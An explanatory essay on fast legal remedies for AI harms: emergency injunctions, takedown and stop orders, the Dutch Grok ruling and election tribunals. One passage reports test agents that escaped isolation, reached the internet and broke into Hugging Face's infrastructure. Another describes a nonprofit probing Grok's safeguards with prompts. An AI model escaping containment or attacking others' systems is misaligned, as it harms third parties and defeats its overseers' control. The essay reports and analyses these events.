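# Rapid adjudication of AI harms: tribunals and emergency orders for cases that cannot wait for ordinary courts

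## Which AI harms cannot wait for an ordinary court?

Rapid adjudication of AI harms means ruling within hours or days on a dispute about an AI system or its output. It is needed when most of the damage would happen before an ordinary lawsuit reached a first hearing, as with a faked recording released two days before a vote, an app that makes sexual images of real people, or a program running out of control on someone else's computers. Most of the legal tools predate AI. Courts have long issued emergency injunctions, and aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type before anyone knows why one crashed.

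A 2026 dispute in Colorado illustrates the timing problem. On August 5 a state senator, Cathy Kipp, complained to the secretary of state about an AI-generated video of her that a libertarian think tank, the Independence Institute, had posted on social media. According to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's deepfake disclosure law*, she relied on a 2024 statute that requires a disclosure on deepfakes of candidates close to an election. (A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, images or video that falsely show a person saying or doing something.) Kipp is listed as a sponsor of that statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024), which also lets candidates sue. In October the headline of CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) called the case the first of its kind.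 On November 25, three weeks after the November 3 election, Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported that a hearing officer had dismissed the complaint. The officer held that the video, which showed Kipp as a grocery cashier, was protected parody and satire.

Sixteen weeks is quick for a court case, but a ruling for Kipp at the end of it would not have helped the voters who had already seen the video. On the other hand, an official who had ordered the video down on August 6 would have removed lawful satire for the whole campaign. Lawyers would call that a wrongful order, meaning one that full proceedings would show to be a mistake. The opposite mistake is a wrongful refusal, and any body that works fast will make some of both.

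A full civil suit takes much longer than Kipp's complaint did. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that hiQ v. LinkedIn, a dispute over whether LinkedIn could block a company that automatically copied data from its site, ran for more than five years before a district court upheld LinkedIn's contractual restrictions. That case was slower than most because it went up to the Supreme Court and back, but even a suit a tenth as long would have outlasted Kipp's campaign.

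### What a fast order is

A rapid body is a court, tribunal, regulator or panel that can issue a binding order within hours or days of a complaint. It usually issues an interim order, which is temporary and comes before anyone has decided the full facts. American lawyers call this a preliminary injunction, and others call it an interlocutory injunction.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, asked for two interim orders in the summer of 2026. Minnesota had banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude ones, and xAI wanted a federal court to block the ban. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the court refused a temporary restraining order, the quickest and shortest-lived American form, on July 31, one day before the law took effect. It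 refused a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted for the whole lawsuit, on September 4. The applicant here was the AI company. Interim orders are as open to the makers of a technology as to the people it hurts.

A without-notice order, or ex parte order, is an interim order that a judge makes after hearing only the applicant. This is plainly unfair to the other side, but judges tolerate it when a warning would let them move or destroy whatever is at issue, when there is no time to find them, or when nobody knows who they are. In AMP v. Persons Unknown, a 2011 English case that Perez discusses, a woman whose phone had gone missing won an injunction barring unidentified defendants from passing on intimate images from it.

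Most of these applications depend partly on showing irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later judgment or payment cannot repair. A lost election counts, but an unpaid invoice normally doesn't. Applicants also have to treat the harm as urgent. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, waited 16 months after the state passed its 2023 ban on election deepfakes before asking a federal court to suspend it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court held the delay against her because it undercut the "sense of urgency" that such a request normally carries.

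Appeals are slow, even when the decision being appealed was about urgency. In Franson's case, the opening brief was filed on April 18, 2025, and the ruling came nearly ten months later, on February 9, 2026, according to her lawyers' account in HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*. In a fast-moving case, it therefore often matters more whether anyone gets a stay, which suspends an order, a law or a proceeding until a court has decided something else. A stay can come quickly. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI antidiscrimination law four days after xAI, the US Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked to put the case on hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Nobody opposed that request, however, and a contested one could take longer.

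Orders also differ in what they act on, and an applicant who asks for the wrong kind can win and still change very little. A takedown order requires an online service to remove or disable access to specified material. A stop order requires its recipient to suspend, restrict or withdraw an AI system, model or service.

### Content, services and agents

Urgent AI cases come in three kinds: content that spreads, a service that keeps producing harm, and an agent or model that keeps acting.

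As content spreads, more people see it every hour and there are more copies to find. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake video of a Scottish Labour councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review, and it stayed up. Ten months later, on September 17, 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body whose content rulings bind the company, ordered Meta to remove it (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate*, 2026). The video and the album around it had drawn more than 5,000 views, which is a small audience for Facebook but larger relative to a councillor's small electorate.

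A takedown order can still help after the material has spread. In PJS v. News Group Newspapers, the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction in force even though the private information had already been published abroad and online, because further publication could add to the intrusion and distress. This reasoning applies strongly to sexual images. It applies to an election deepfake only until the polls close, since a later order may protect the candidate's reputation but can't undo the deepfake's effect on the vote.

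Without an order, the target of a deepfake depends on the other side's goodwill. About five weeks before the vote, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent Derrick Van Orden a letter telling him to stop posting AI videos that had her saying things she never said (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). He replied in public with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist."

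When a service produces harmful images, removing one does not stop it from making more. The number of victims grows, and each new image begins to spread on its own. An order can still protect people the service has not yet reached, but only if it stops the part that does the harm. Perez gives the example of Everalbum, a photo company that trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting the pictures would have left the company with the model, so in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the model as well.

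Regulators can restrict a service quickly. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information in 2023, Italy's data protection authority imposed an immediate temporary limit on the processing of Italian users' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report how it had responded. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. When a whole service is switched off, people who were using it harmlessly lose it too.

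An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with limited supervision. While an agent is out of control, it can keep reaching more machines and accounts and taking more actions that nobody can undo. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

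If Hugging Face had called a judge on the first night, the judge would have had no defendant to name. The judge could perhaps have ordered a hosting or network provider to cut the traffic, and could have issued a preservation order, which requires logs, model versions and other evidence to be kept unchanged. Cutting the traffic can prevent further actions by the agent, but as Perez points out, stopping an agent does not undo a trade it has already completed. A stop at one point may also leave the activity running elsewhere, and some tasks are dangerous to interrupt halfway.

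### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, has tried to count how often somebody interrupts an AI system that is doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of alleged harms and near harms maintained by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code the remaining 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their answers differed, Perez applied a procedure he had fixed before resolving the full set. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

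In 972 of those incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted a stop only if it came before the harm was complete. For example, a shopping-mall security robot ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but that was too late to count as a stop. The other 241 incidents break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
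|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| Administrative or executive order | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Courts and agencies together account for 99 stops, or about 8% of all the incidents. The built-in "kill switch" comes last.

Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. The gap was legal in 506 of those, because the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use. His example is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It kept influencing bail and sentencing decisions for years after people had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution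 had the job of suspending it. Perez also found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments. The 506 legal gaps are encouraging for anyone who wants to build a rapid body, because a legislature can supply the missing authority.

It is also the least certain number, because it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule automatically classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, including deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove the material. It appears in both models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. This recoding is extreme, since the models might have classified many of those cases as legal gaps without the rule. But a reader who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to screen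 such content in advance will see a much smaller legal gap than Perez does.

The coding was also only moderately reliable. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, though it tends to be low when most cases fall into one category. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The 80% no-stop figure is still fairly robust, at 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without any intervention.

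The database is also limited to reported incidents, and a stop that prevented a harm rarely makes the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that incident databases use different definitions of an incident, and that no widely adopted system collects near misses. So the 80% describes publicized failures, and the rate for AI harms in general could be lower. The counts also show whether a stop came but not how many hours it took.

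Other counts support this. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to code the responses to 1,060 incidents in a different database. The responsible party made a public statement in 51% of them, and 4% ended with a product or feature being discontinued. Popchanovska and colleagues found action by courts or law enforcement in 253 of 1,127 records from the AI Incident Database, about 22%, but their category includes lawsuits that had only been filed. Perez's 41 court-ordered stops are about 3% of his incidents. The last two studies use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many AI incidents reach the legal system without a court halting anything.

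For physical harm and agentic systems, by contrast, the missing element was usually technical. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, this was true of 51 of the 64 involving physical harm and 30 of the 35 involving agentic systems. In most of those cases, even a rapid body with full legal powers would have issued an order that nobody could carry out, which is why Perez would also require operators to keep their systems stoppable. Agentic systems were still stopped more often than simpler tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez reports these breakdowns cautiously because the models' judgments of autonomy were among their least reliable. Most of the agents in his data are also not the kind that broke into Hugging Face in July, after his snapshot was taken. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, eight involve robots and only six involve software agents.

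## How do judges decide before the facts are known?

A judge who hears an urgent application has usually seen only a few documents or screenshots, sometimes from only one side, and has no time to find out who is right. The judge therefore has to weigh the damage from wrongly refusing an order against the damage from wrongly granting one.

### The American and English tests

The leading American case concerns naval sonar. Environmental groups sued the US Navy over training exercises off southern California, arguing that the Navy should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. According to the opinion in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, held in the UN Environment Programme's legal database, the Navy replied that 40 years of sonar training there had caused no documented injury to a marine mammal. The lower courts restricted the sonar anyway. In 2008 the Supreme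 Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged.

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), published by Justia, requires an applicant to show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The appeals court had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court found too lenient. According to UNEP's summary, the justices also thought that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed any harm to the animals, so the groups would have lost even with a strong case.

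Judge Donovan Frank applied the same considerations when he denied xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's nudification ban. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he held it against the company that it had sued just before the law took effect. He also weighed the financial and psychological harm to the people in the images. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for the full case. In the meantime, the state can impose fines of $500,000 per violation, although a court may still strike down the law.

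English judges set a lower bar for the strength of the claim. In *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* (1975), an American company wanted to stop a rival from selling dissolving surgical stitches that it said infringed its patent. The first judge granted an interim injunction, the Court of Appeal discharged it, and the House of Lords restored it. The Lords held that an applicant need not show a better than even chance of winning, or anything close to it. The claim only has to raise a serious question, meaning one that is not "frivolous or vexatious," according to *Interim Injunctions in Patents Cases*, a summary of the decision.

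The judge then considers whether damages after a trial would compensate the applicant. If they would, and the defendant could pay them, the judge normally refuses the order. If they would not, the judge considers whether the applicant could compensate the defendant if the order turned out to be wrong. If money could not adequately compensate either side, the judge weighs the "balance of convenience", roughly who stands to lose more, and when in doubt preserves the status quo. Hill (2025) reports in *Commercial Injunction* that the Court of Appeal restated these principles in 2025, in a case involving the delivery company Yodel. Sawtell points out in *Injunctions* that judges often find it hard to say whether damages would be adequate. In practice they predict which ruling is more likely to cause harm that nobody can remedy.

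Two parts of the English approach fit AI harms badly. One is the preference for preserving the status quo, because the target of a deepfake and the person who posted it will disagree about whether that means the situation before or after the upload. The other is the assumption that a trial will follow and correct any mistake. For a video released two days before a vote, the interim ruling is the only one that matters. In NWL v Woods (1979), the House of Lords told judges to give more weight to the applicant's chances of winning when an interim ruling would in practice end the dispute. A Canadian court applying Cyanamid, in a ruling published by Federal Judicial Affairs Canada, similarly asked whether an injunction would "finally dispose of the matter." An election tribunal would have to consider the merits for the same reason, however little time it had.

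### Protecting the absent side

Anyone who seeks a without-notice order has to put the other side's case as well as their own. English lawyers call this the duty of full and frank disclosure. In Brink's Mat v Elcombe (1988), the Court of Appeal said that an applicant must make proper inquiries and tell the judge every material fact, including the unhelpful ones. If the applicant leaves out something important, even innocently, the judge can discharge the order. American rules of professional conduct impose a similar duty on lawyers at hearings held without the other side. If Cathy Kipp had gone to a judge without notice in August, her lawyer would have had to tell the judge that the think tank would probably call the video satire.

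These orders also expire quickly. Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a temporary restraining order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days. A judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. The applicant's lawyer must certify in writing what they did to give notice, or why none should be required. The restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice. English judges set a second hearing, called the return date, usually within days or a couple of weeks. Both sides argue at that hearing, and the applicant has to justify the order again.

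The last safeguard is compensation for anyone the court wrongly restrains. In the United States, Rule 65 requires the applicant to give security for these losses, usually a bond. The bond generally caps what the defendant can recover, and the Supreme Court said in W.R. Grace v. Local 759 (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages if there was no bond. English applicants give an undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to pay for such losses if it later orders them to. An undertaking usually has no cap, but the defendant can recover only what the applicant is able to pay.

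Security works well between companies, but a teenager whose classmates have made nude images of her cannot promise to cover a platform's losses. American judges often accept a nominal bond from public-interest groups, and English courts usually require no such promise from public authorities enforcing the law. Money also poorly compensates a satirist whom a judge silences in the last week of a campaign. A rapid body would therefore have to rely more on disclosure and early review than commercial courts do.

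### The cost of each mistake

John Leubsdorf, an American law professor, argued in the Harvard Law Review in 1978 that interim orders should have a single aim: to minimize the irreparable loss of legal rights that judges can expect to cause by deciding in a hurry. Judge Richard Posner put the idea into algebra in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge should grant the order when

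P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the applicant would win after a full trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses the order and the applicant is in the right. Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order and the defendant is in the right.

The derivation is short. Refusing is a mistake only if the applicant deserved to win. That has probability P, so the expected cost of refusing is P × Hp. Granting is a mistake only if the defendant deserved to win, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × Hd. The judge picks whichever is cheaper. Solving for P gives a threshold:

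P > Hd / (Hp + Hd)

Suppose a candidate asks a judge to order a platform to remove a video that she says is an unlawful deepfake. If she is right, leaving it up will do 100 units of harm. If she is wrong, removing it will do 40 units of harm to the person who posted it. The judge should order removal if the chance that the video is unlawful exceeds 40 / (100 + 40), or about 29%, even if the video is probably lawful. If a court granted many orders where that chance was 30%, seven in ten of them would be wrongful. The rule minimizes total harm, but it can do so by allowing many small mistakes to avoid a few large ones.

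A bond from the applicant reduces Hd, the defendant's irreparable harm, which lets judges act on weaker evidence. If the bond would cover 30 of the defendant's 40 units of harm, only 10 are irreparable and the threshold falls to about 0.09.

Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in American Hospital Supply, objected to reducing a flexible judgment to a formula. Nobody can measure the inputs, and the answer is sensitive to them. If Hd in the example could be anything from 20 to 80, the threshold could be anything from 0.17 to 0.44. Posner replied that the formula summarized what judges already weighed and that he did not expect them to calculate. That defense is reasonable, but the formula does not reveal when its inputs are wrong. A judge who has heard only one side will tend to overestimate P, and applicants have a strong incentive to exaggerate Hp.

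It is also unclear what should count as harm. Leubsdorf wrote about lost rights and Posner about harm in general, which makes it natural to measure harm in dollars. A company that earns millions a day from an image generator can show a large harm to the defendant (Hd), but a person whose face the generator has put on a nude body may have little financial loss. If judges mainly count financial losses, the rule favors the company.

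The basic version also leaves out harm to outsiders. Perez illustrates this with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in the steps for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Yet pressing the button without cause can injure the other people on the escalator. In an earlier case, Roland Machinery v. Dresser Industries (1984), Posner accepted that judges must also weigh such effects on third parties. These effects could be the largest factor in deciding whether to order the shutdown of a widely used AI service.

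The formula also conflicts with a strict reading of Winter, because it can favor an applicant with a 30% chance of winning, who is not "likely" to win. American appeals courts disagree about how strictly to read Winter. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 2009 that an applicant must satisfy each part of the test separately, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2011 that serious questions on the merits can be enough if the hardships tip sharply toward the applicant. Posner's own court, the Seventh Circuit, accepted a "better than negligible" chance of success until 2020. English judges start closer to Posner's formula, because under Cyanamid they need only a modest claim before comparing the harms.

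### What waiting does to the threshold

Hp should include only the harm that an order can still prevent, which shrinks by the hour when content is spreading. Suppose it halves every six hours. If the judge waits 24 hours for better evidence, Hp falls from 100 to 6.25. If Hd is still 40, the threshold rises to 40 / 46.25, or about 0.86. A judge who was right to act on a 29% chance on Monday morning would need a chance of about 86% by Tuesday morning, because an order could then prevent much less harm.

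Waiting for better evidence can do more harm than acting without it. If P = 0.5, an immediate order has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30. Suppose the judge could instead learn the truth for certain by waiting 24 hours. The judge would then make no wrongful orders, but the benefit of a justified order would have fallen to 6.25, so the expected benefit would be only 0.5 × 6.25, or about 3. On these figures, waiting is better only if conclusive evidence arrives within about four and a half hours.

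So far Hd has stayed at 40, which suits a company that would lose about as much from a shutdown starting tomorrow as from one starting today. But the value of a lawful campaign video to the person who posted it also fades as people see it and the vote approaches. The table gives the threshold after a 24-hour wait for different rates of fading, with Hp halving every six hours in each case.

| Cost of silencing a lawful item | Hd after 24 hours | Threshold for P |
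|---|---|---|
| Does not fade | 40 | 0.86 |
| Halves every 24 hours | 20 | 0.76 |
| Halves every 12 hours | 10 | 0.62 |
| Halves every 6 hours | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Halves every 3 hours | 0.16 | 0.02 |

When both harms fade at the same rate, the threshold stays the same but the stakes shrink. At P = 0.5, the expected benefit of an order falls to a sixteenth of its value in one day, from 30 to about 2. If the speaker's interest fades faster than the victim's, delay makes an order easier to justify, because most of the people the speaker wanted to reach have already seen the item.

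Fading also determines how much a short expiry helps. Consider an order that lasts 24 hours, followed by a hearing that decides correctly. If the applicant was right, the order prevents 93.75 units of harm. If the defendant is a company that would lose 40 units evenly over a 20-day shutdown, it loses 2 units in one day, and the threshold for the short order is only about 0.02, which is a strong argument for brief emergency stops of commercial services. If the defendant is a satirist whose video loses half its value every six hours, the same 24 hours destroy 37.5 of the 40 units, and the threshold is 0.29, the same as for an order with no early review.

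All of these numbers are invented, because nobody has measured such half-lives for enough deepfakes to provide real ones. They still show that a rapid body needs separate rules for content and services, since a short order does little harm to a service but may harm topical speech as much as a permanent order would.

### Why orders against speech are harder to get

A judge who treated speech like commercial goods would restrain too much of it. An order harms the audience as well as the speaker, and it harms other speakers who keep quiet for fear of an order of their own. These losses are scattered and hard to prove in a short hearing, so a judge will tend to underestimate Hd, the harm done by a wrongly granted order. The applicant may also be an official whom the speech criticizes.

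In the English case Hubbard v Pitt (1976), an estate agent wanted to stop protesters from picketing its premises. Oxford University Press' *Interim injunctions question* explains that the majority of the Court of Appeal applied the ordinary test from Cyanamid and restrained the protesters because there was a serious question to try and the balance of convenience favored an injunction. The majority did not require the agent to show even a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if unanswered. Parliament has since made it harder to restrain publication. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge may not do so before trial unless the applicant is likely to show that publication should not be allowed. In Cream Holdings v Banerjee (2004), the House of Lords read "likely" as usually meaning more likely than not, but allowed a lower standard where the consequences of publication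 would be especially grave, or where the judge needs a short order to have time to hear the application properly.

American law is stricter still, and Freedman v. Maryland (1965) set its main procedural rules. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, as Maryland law required. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because an exhibitor who was refused a license had to go to court to challenge the refusal, and the court had no deadline to rule. In the only reported Maryland case that indicated how long this took, the first court ruling took four months and the film's final clearance took six.

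The Court set three requirements for any such scheme. The censor must go to court and bear the burden of proving that the speech is unprotected. Any restraint before a judge rules may last only for a brief, specified period and may only preserve the status quo. The final judicial decision must come promptly. The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model, in which the trial came one day after the parties joined issue and the judge ruled within two days of the trial's end. The justices already thought in 1965 that a court could decide a speech case in days, and they wanted that speed to protect the speaker.

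Maryland's board acted before anyone saw a film. A takedown order usually comes after publication, but American courts still generally treat an order that forbids further publication as a prior restraint, especially when no court has yet found the speech unlawful. In Carroll v. Princess Anne (1968), officials had blocked a white supremacist group's rally with a court order they obtained without trying to notify the group. The Supreme Court held that an order restricting speech without notice is unacceptable unless the applicant shows that notice was impossible. An American agency with power over deepfakes would therefore probably have to contact the person who posted a video, start the court case itself and get a ruling within days.

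Garcia v. Google shows what can go wrong when a court issues an order quickly but the rest of the case moves slowly. Cindy Lee Garcia, an actress, earned about $500 for a small part in what she understood to be an adventure film. The producer dubbed over her lines so that she appeared to insult the Prophet Muhammad, in effect making a deepfake with older tools. In 2012 he put the result on YouTube, which Google owns, as a trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*. An Egyptian cleric called for the deaths of the people involved, and Garcia received death threats.

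Garcia asked a federal court to order the film taken down, arguing that she held a copyright in her five-second performance. The trial judge refused. In February 2014 two of three appeals judges disagreed and gave Google 24 hours to remove every copy, at first telling it to keep the order secret. Days later they allowed versions without Garcia in them. In May 2015 a larger panel of the same court dissolved the injunction, with one judge dissenting. It held that copyright law did not give Garcia a separate right in her performance. It accepted that the threats against her were real, but said that copyright protects an author's interest in a work and does not provide a remedy for danger or distress. The majority also criticized the earlier panel for giving too little weight to free speech.

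The first panel counted a very large harm to the applicant (Hp), but the legal claim did not protect against that kind of harm. Leubsdorf's version of the formula guards against this mistake better than Posner's because it counts only losses of legal rights. Sympathy for an applicant in real danger may also have made a weak claim look stronger. The wrongful order stayed in force for nearly 15 months, mostly because review was slow, and during that time YouTube's users could not see a film at the center of an international political controversy.

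### The Grok order in Amsterdam

The clearest use of these procedures against an AI service came from a Dutch court in March 2026. Dutch summary proceedings (*kort geding*) let a single judge issue an immediately enforceable order after a short hearing. Offlimits, a nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI ("X.AI" in the judgment) and the two companies that operate the social network X, one American and one Irish. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, and describes the ruling as Europe's first binding injunction against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content.

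The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) sets out the chronology. Around December 29, 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit posted images with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The companies introduced restrictions in January. Offlimits sent a formal demand on February 4 and got no answer. It applied to the court on February 19 and was given a hearing date of March 12. The judge ruled on March 26, five weeks after the application and 11 weeks after the surge the campaign group measured.

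Both sides agreed that Grok should not make such images but disagreed about whether it still could. On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that it could. Three days later Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, without any check that he had consented. Offlimits also generated sexualized images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. It sent the companies examples on March 11, the day before the hearing. The companies answered that they had repeated the prompts and that the version of Grok built into X had refused them.

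That was thin evidence, and the judge did not claim to know how often the safeguards failed. It was enough that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about them and the companies had not dispelled it. The companies' own statements made the doubt harder to dispel. They said that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. They had not tested prompts specifying an underage person, because such tests are illegal. The measures they described covered the version in X and the website, but apparently not the standalone app. The judge did not decide the legal status of the images of the girl, because her age was impossible to establish.

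In effect, the judge asked the party with access to the safeguards to prove that they worked. Under Freedman, the side that wants the restraint bears the burden of proof, so an American court might well have handled this differently. The balance of harms supports the Dutch approach on these facts. The companies said they wanted the same result as Offlimits, which made it hard for them to argue that an order would do them much harm. The judge observed that they would owe no penalties if the images were impossible to make. But a ban that tolerates no failures could lead a company to switch off lawful image editing as well, and the judgment contains no estimate of that loss.

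X.AI also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that this might matter for liability, but that X.AI was the right party to restrain because it controls what Grok can do. Offlimits did not have to name individual victims, because Dutch law lets a suitable foundation sue on behalf of a group. People therefore do not have to identify themselves in court to stop the spread of their own images.

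The court prohibited X.AI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The two X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaches these bans. For the American X company, only the ban on undressing images counts, because the court lacked jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed abroad. Each of the three companies must confirm in writing that it has complied and how, and faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million. The court did not require Offlimits to give security.

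The order could have effects far outside the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where the people in its images live, it can no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world. For that function, the judgment covers only Dutch residents, so X.AI could try to comply by identifying them, though it is hard to see how it could tell from a photograph where someone lives.

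No appeal had come to light by early December 2026, and Golunova's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026), mentions none. There is also no public record of whether the companies have paid any penalties. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. Whether those images breached the Dutch order depends on who was in them and when Grok made or distributed them.

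Other proceedings about the same images have moved more slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on January 26, 2026, more than three weeks before Offlimits applied to the court. It had no outcome by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) called for meaningful enforcement in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Commission is examining how X assesses and manages risk across the EU, a much larger question than whether Grok could still undress someone on March 9. In England, the member of parliament Jess Asato is seeking a High Court order that would make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. By November 20 the case had reached the written defense stage, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*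 (2026).

Dutch summary judges can also be quick and wrong. In 2024 one of them barred the newspaper AD and its sister titles from writing about leaked recordings that concerned Khalid Kasem, a lawyer and television presenter. *Hoe één (1) rechter wekenlange bizarre censuur kon opleggen*, a post on the combative Dutch blog GeenStijl, reports that the Amsterdam appeal court sided with the newspaper about a month later. The appeal judges kept only a ban on naming the person said to have approached Kasem for information, because naming that person could endanger people. A month is much shorter than Garcia's 15 months, but still a long time to keep a newspaper from reporting a current story.

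## What have election tribunals shown about ruling on deepfakes in days?

The Dutch newspaper waited about a month for an appeal court to lift most of a mistaken order. In Brazil, a month is more than half of the official presidential campaign, which ran for seven weeks before the first round in 2026. Election disputes often go to special courts, or to ordinary courts with special deadlines, because the polling date is fixed and the next president must be known before the current term ends. Campaigns also complain about each other constantly, so judges gain experience with similar complaints, such as those about attack ads, and can decide them faster.

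### Ruling after the vote

The best-known election deadlines apply to challenges to the result. Article 140 of Kenya's constitution gives anyone who disputes a presidential election seven days after the result is declared to petition the Supreme Court, and gives the court 14 days from the filing to decide. The court met that deadline in 2013, 2017 and 2022, partly by being strict about evidence. In 2013 it rejected a long affidavit that the losing candidate, Raila Odinga, had filed late. In 2017 it ordered the election commission to open its servers to inspection. The commission gave only partial access, and the majority of judges held this against it when they annulled the result on September 1, two weeks after Odinga's petition. They published their full reasons nearly three weeks later. Odinga then boycotted the new election, and turnout fell from nearly 80% to about 39%.

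British law sets a deadline for filing a challenge to an election result, normally 21 days, but none for deciding it. Phil Woolas kept his seat in parliament for six months after the May 2010 election before an election court removed him for lying about his opponent in campaign leaflets. The Representation of the People Act 1983, under which he was removed, also lets a judge act earlier, by granting an interim injunction against a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct on prima facie proof that it is false. That is a lower bar than English law generally sets for restraining speech before trial.

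Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how disruptive a late remedy can be. On November 24, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most pollsters had barely noticed, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence reports that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, including undisclosed payments to influencers. The court annulled the whole election on December 6, two days before the runoff and after Romanians abroad had started voting.

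The judges annulled Romania's presidential election on their own initiative, after more than nine million people had voted in the first round. They cited undeclared campaign spending and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. Romania barred Georgescu from the new election and did not choose a president until May 18, 2025, nearly six months after the annulled vote.

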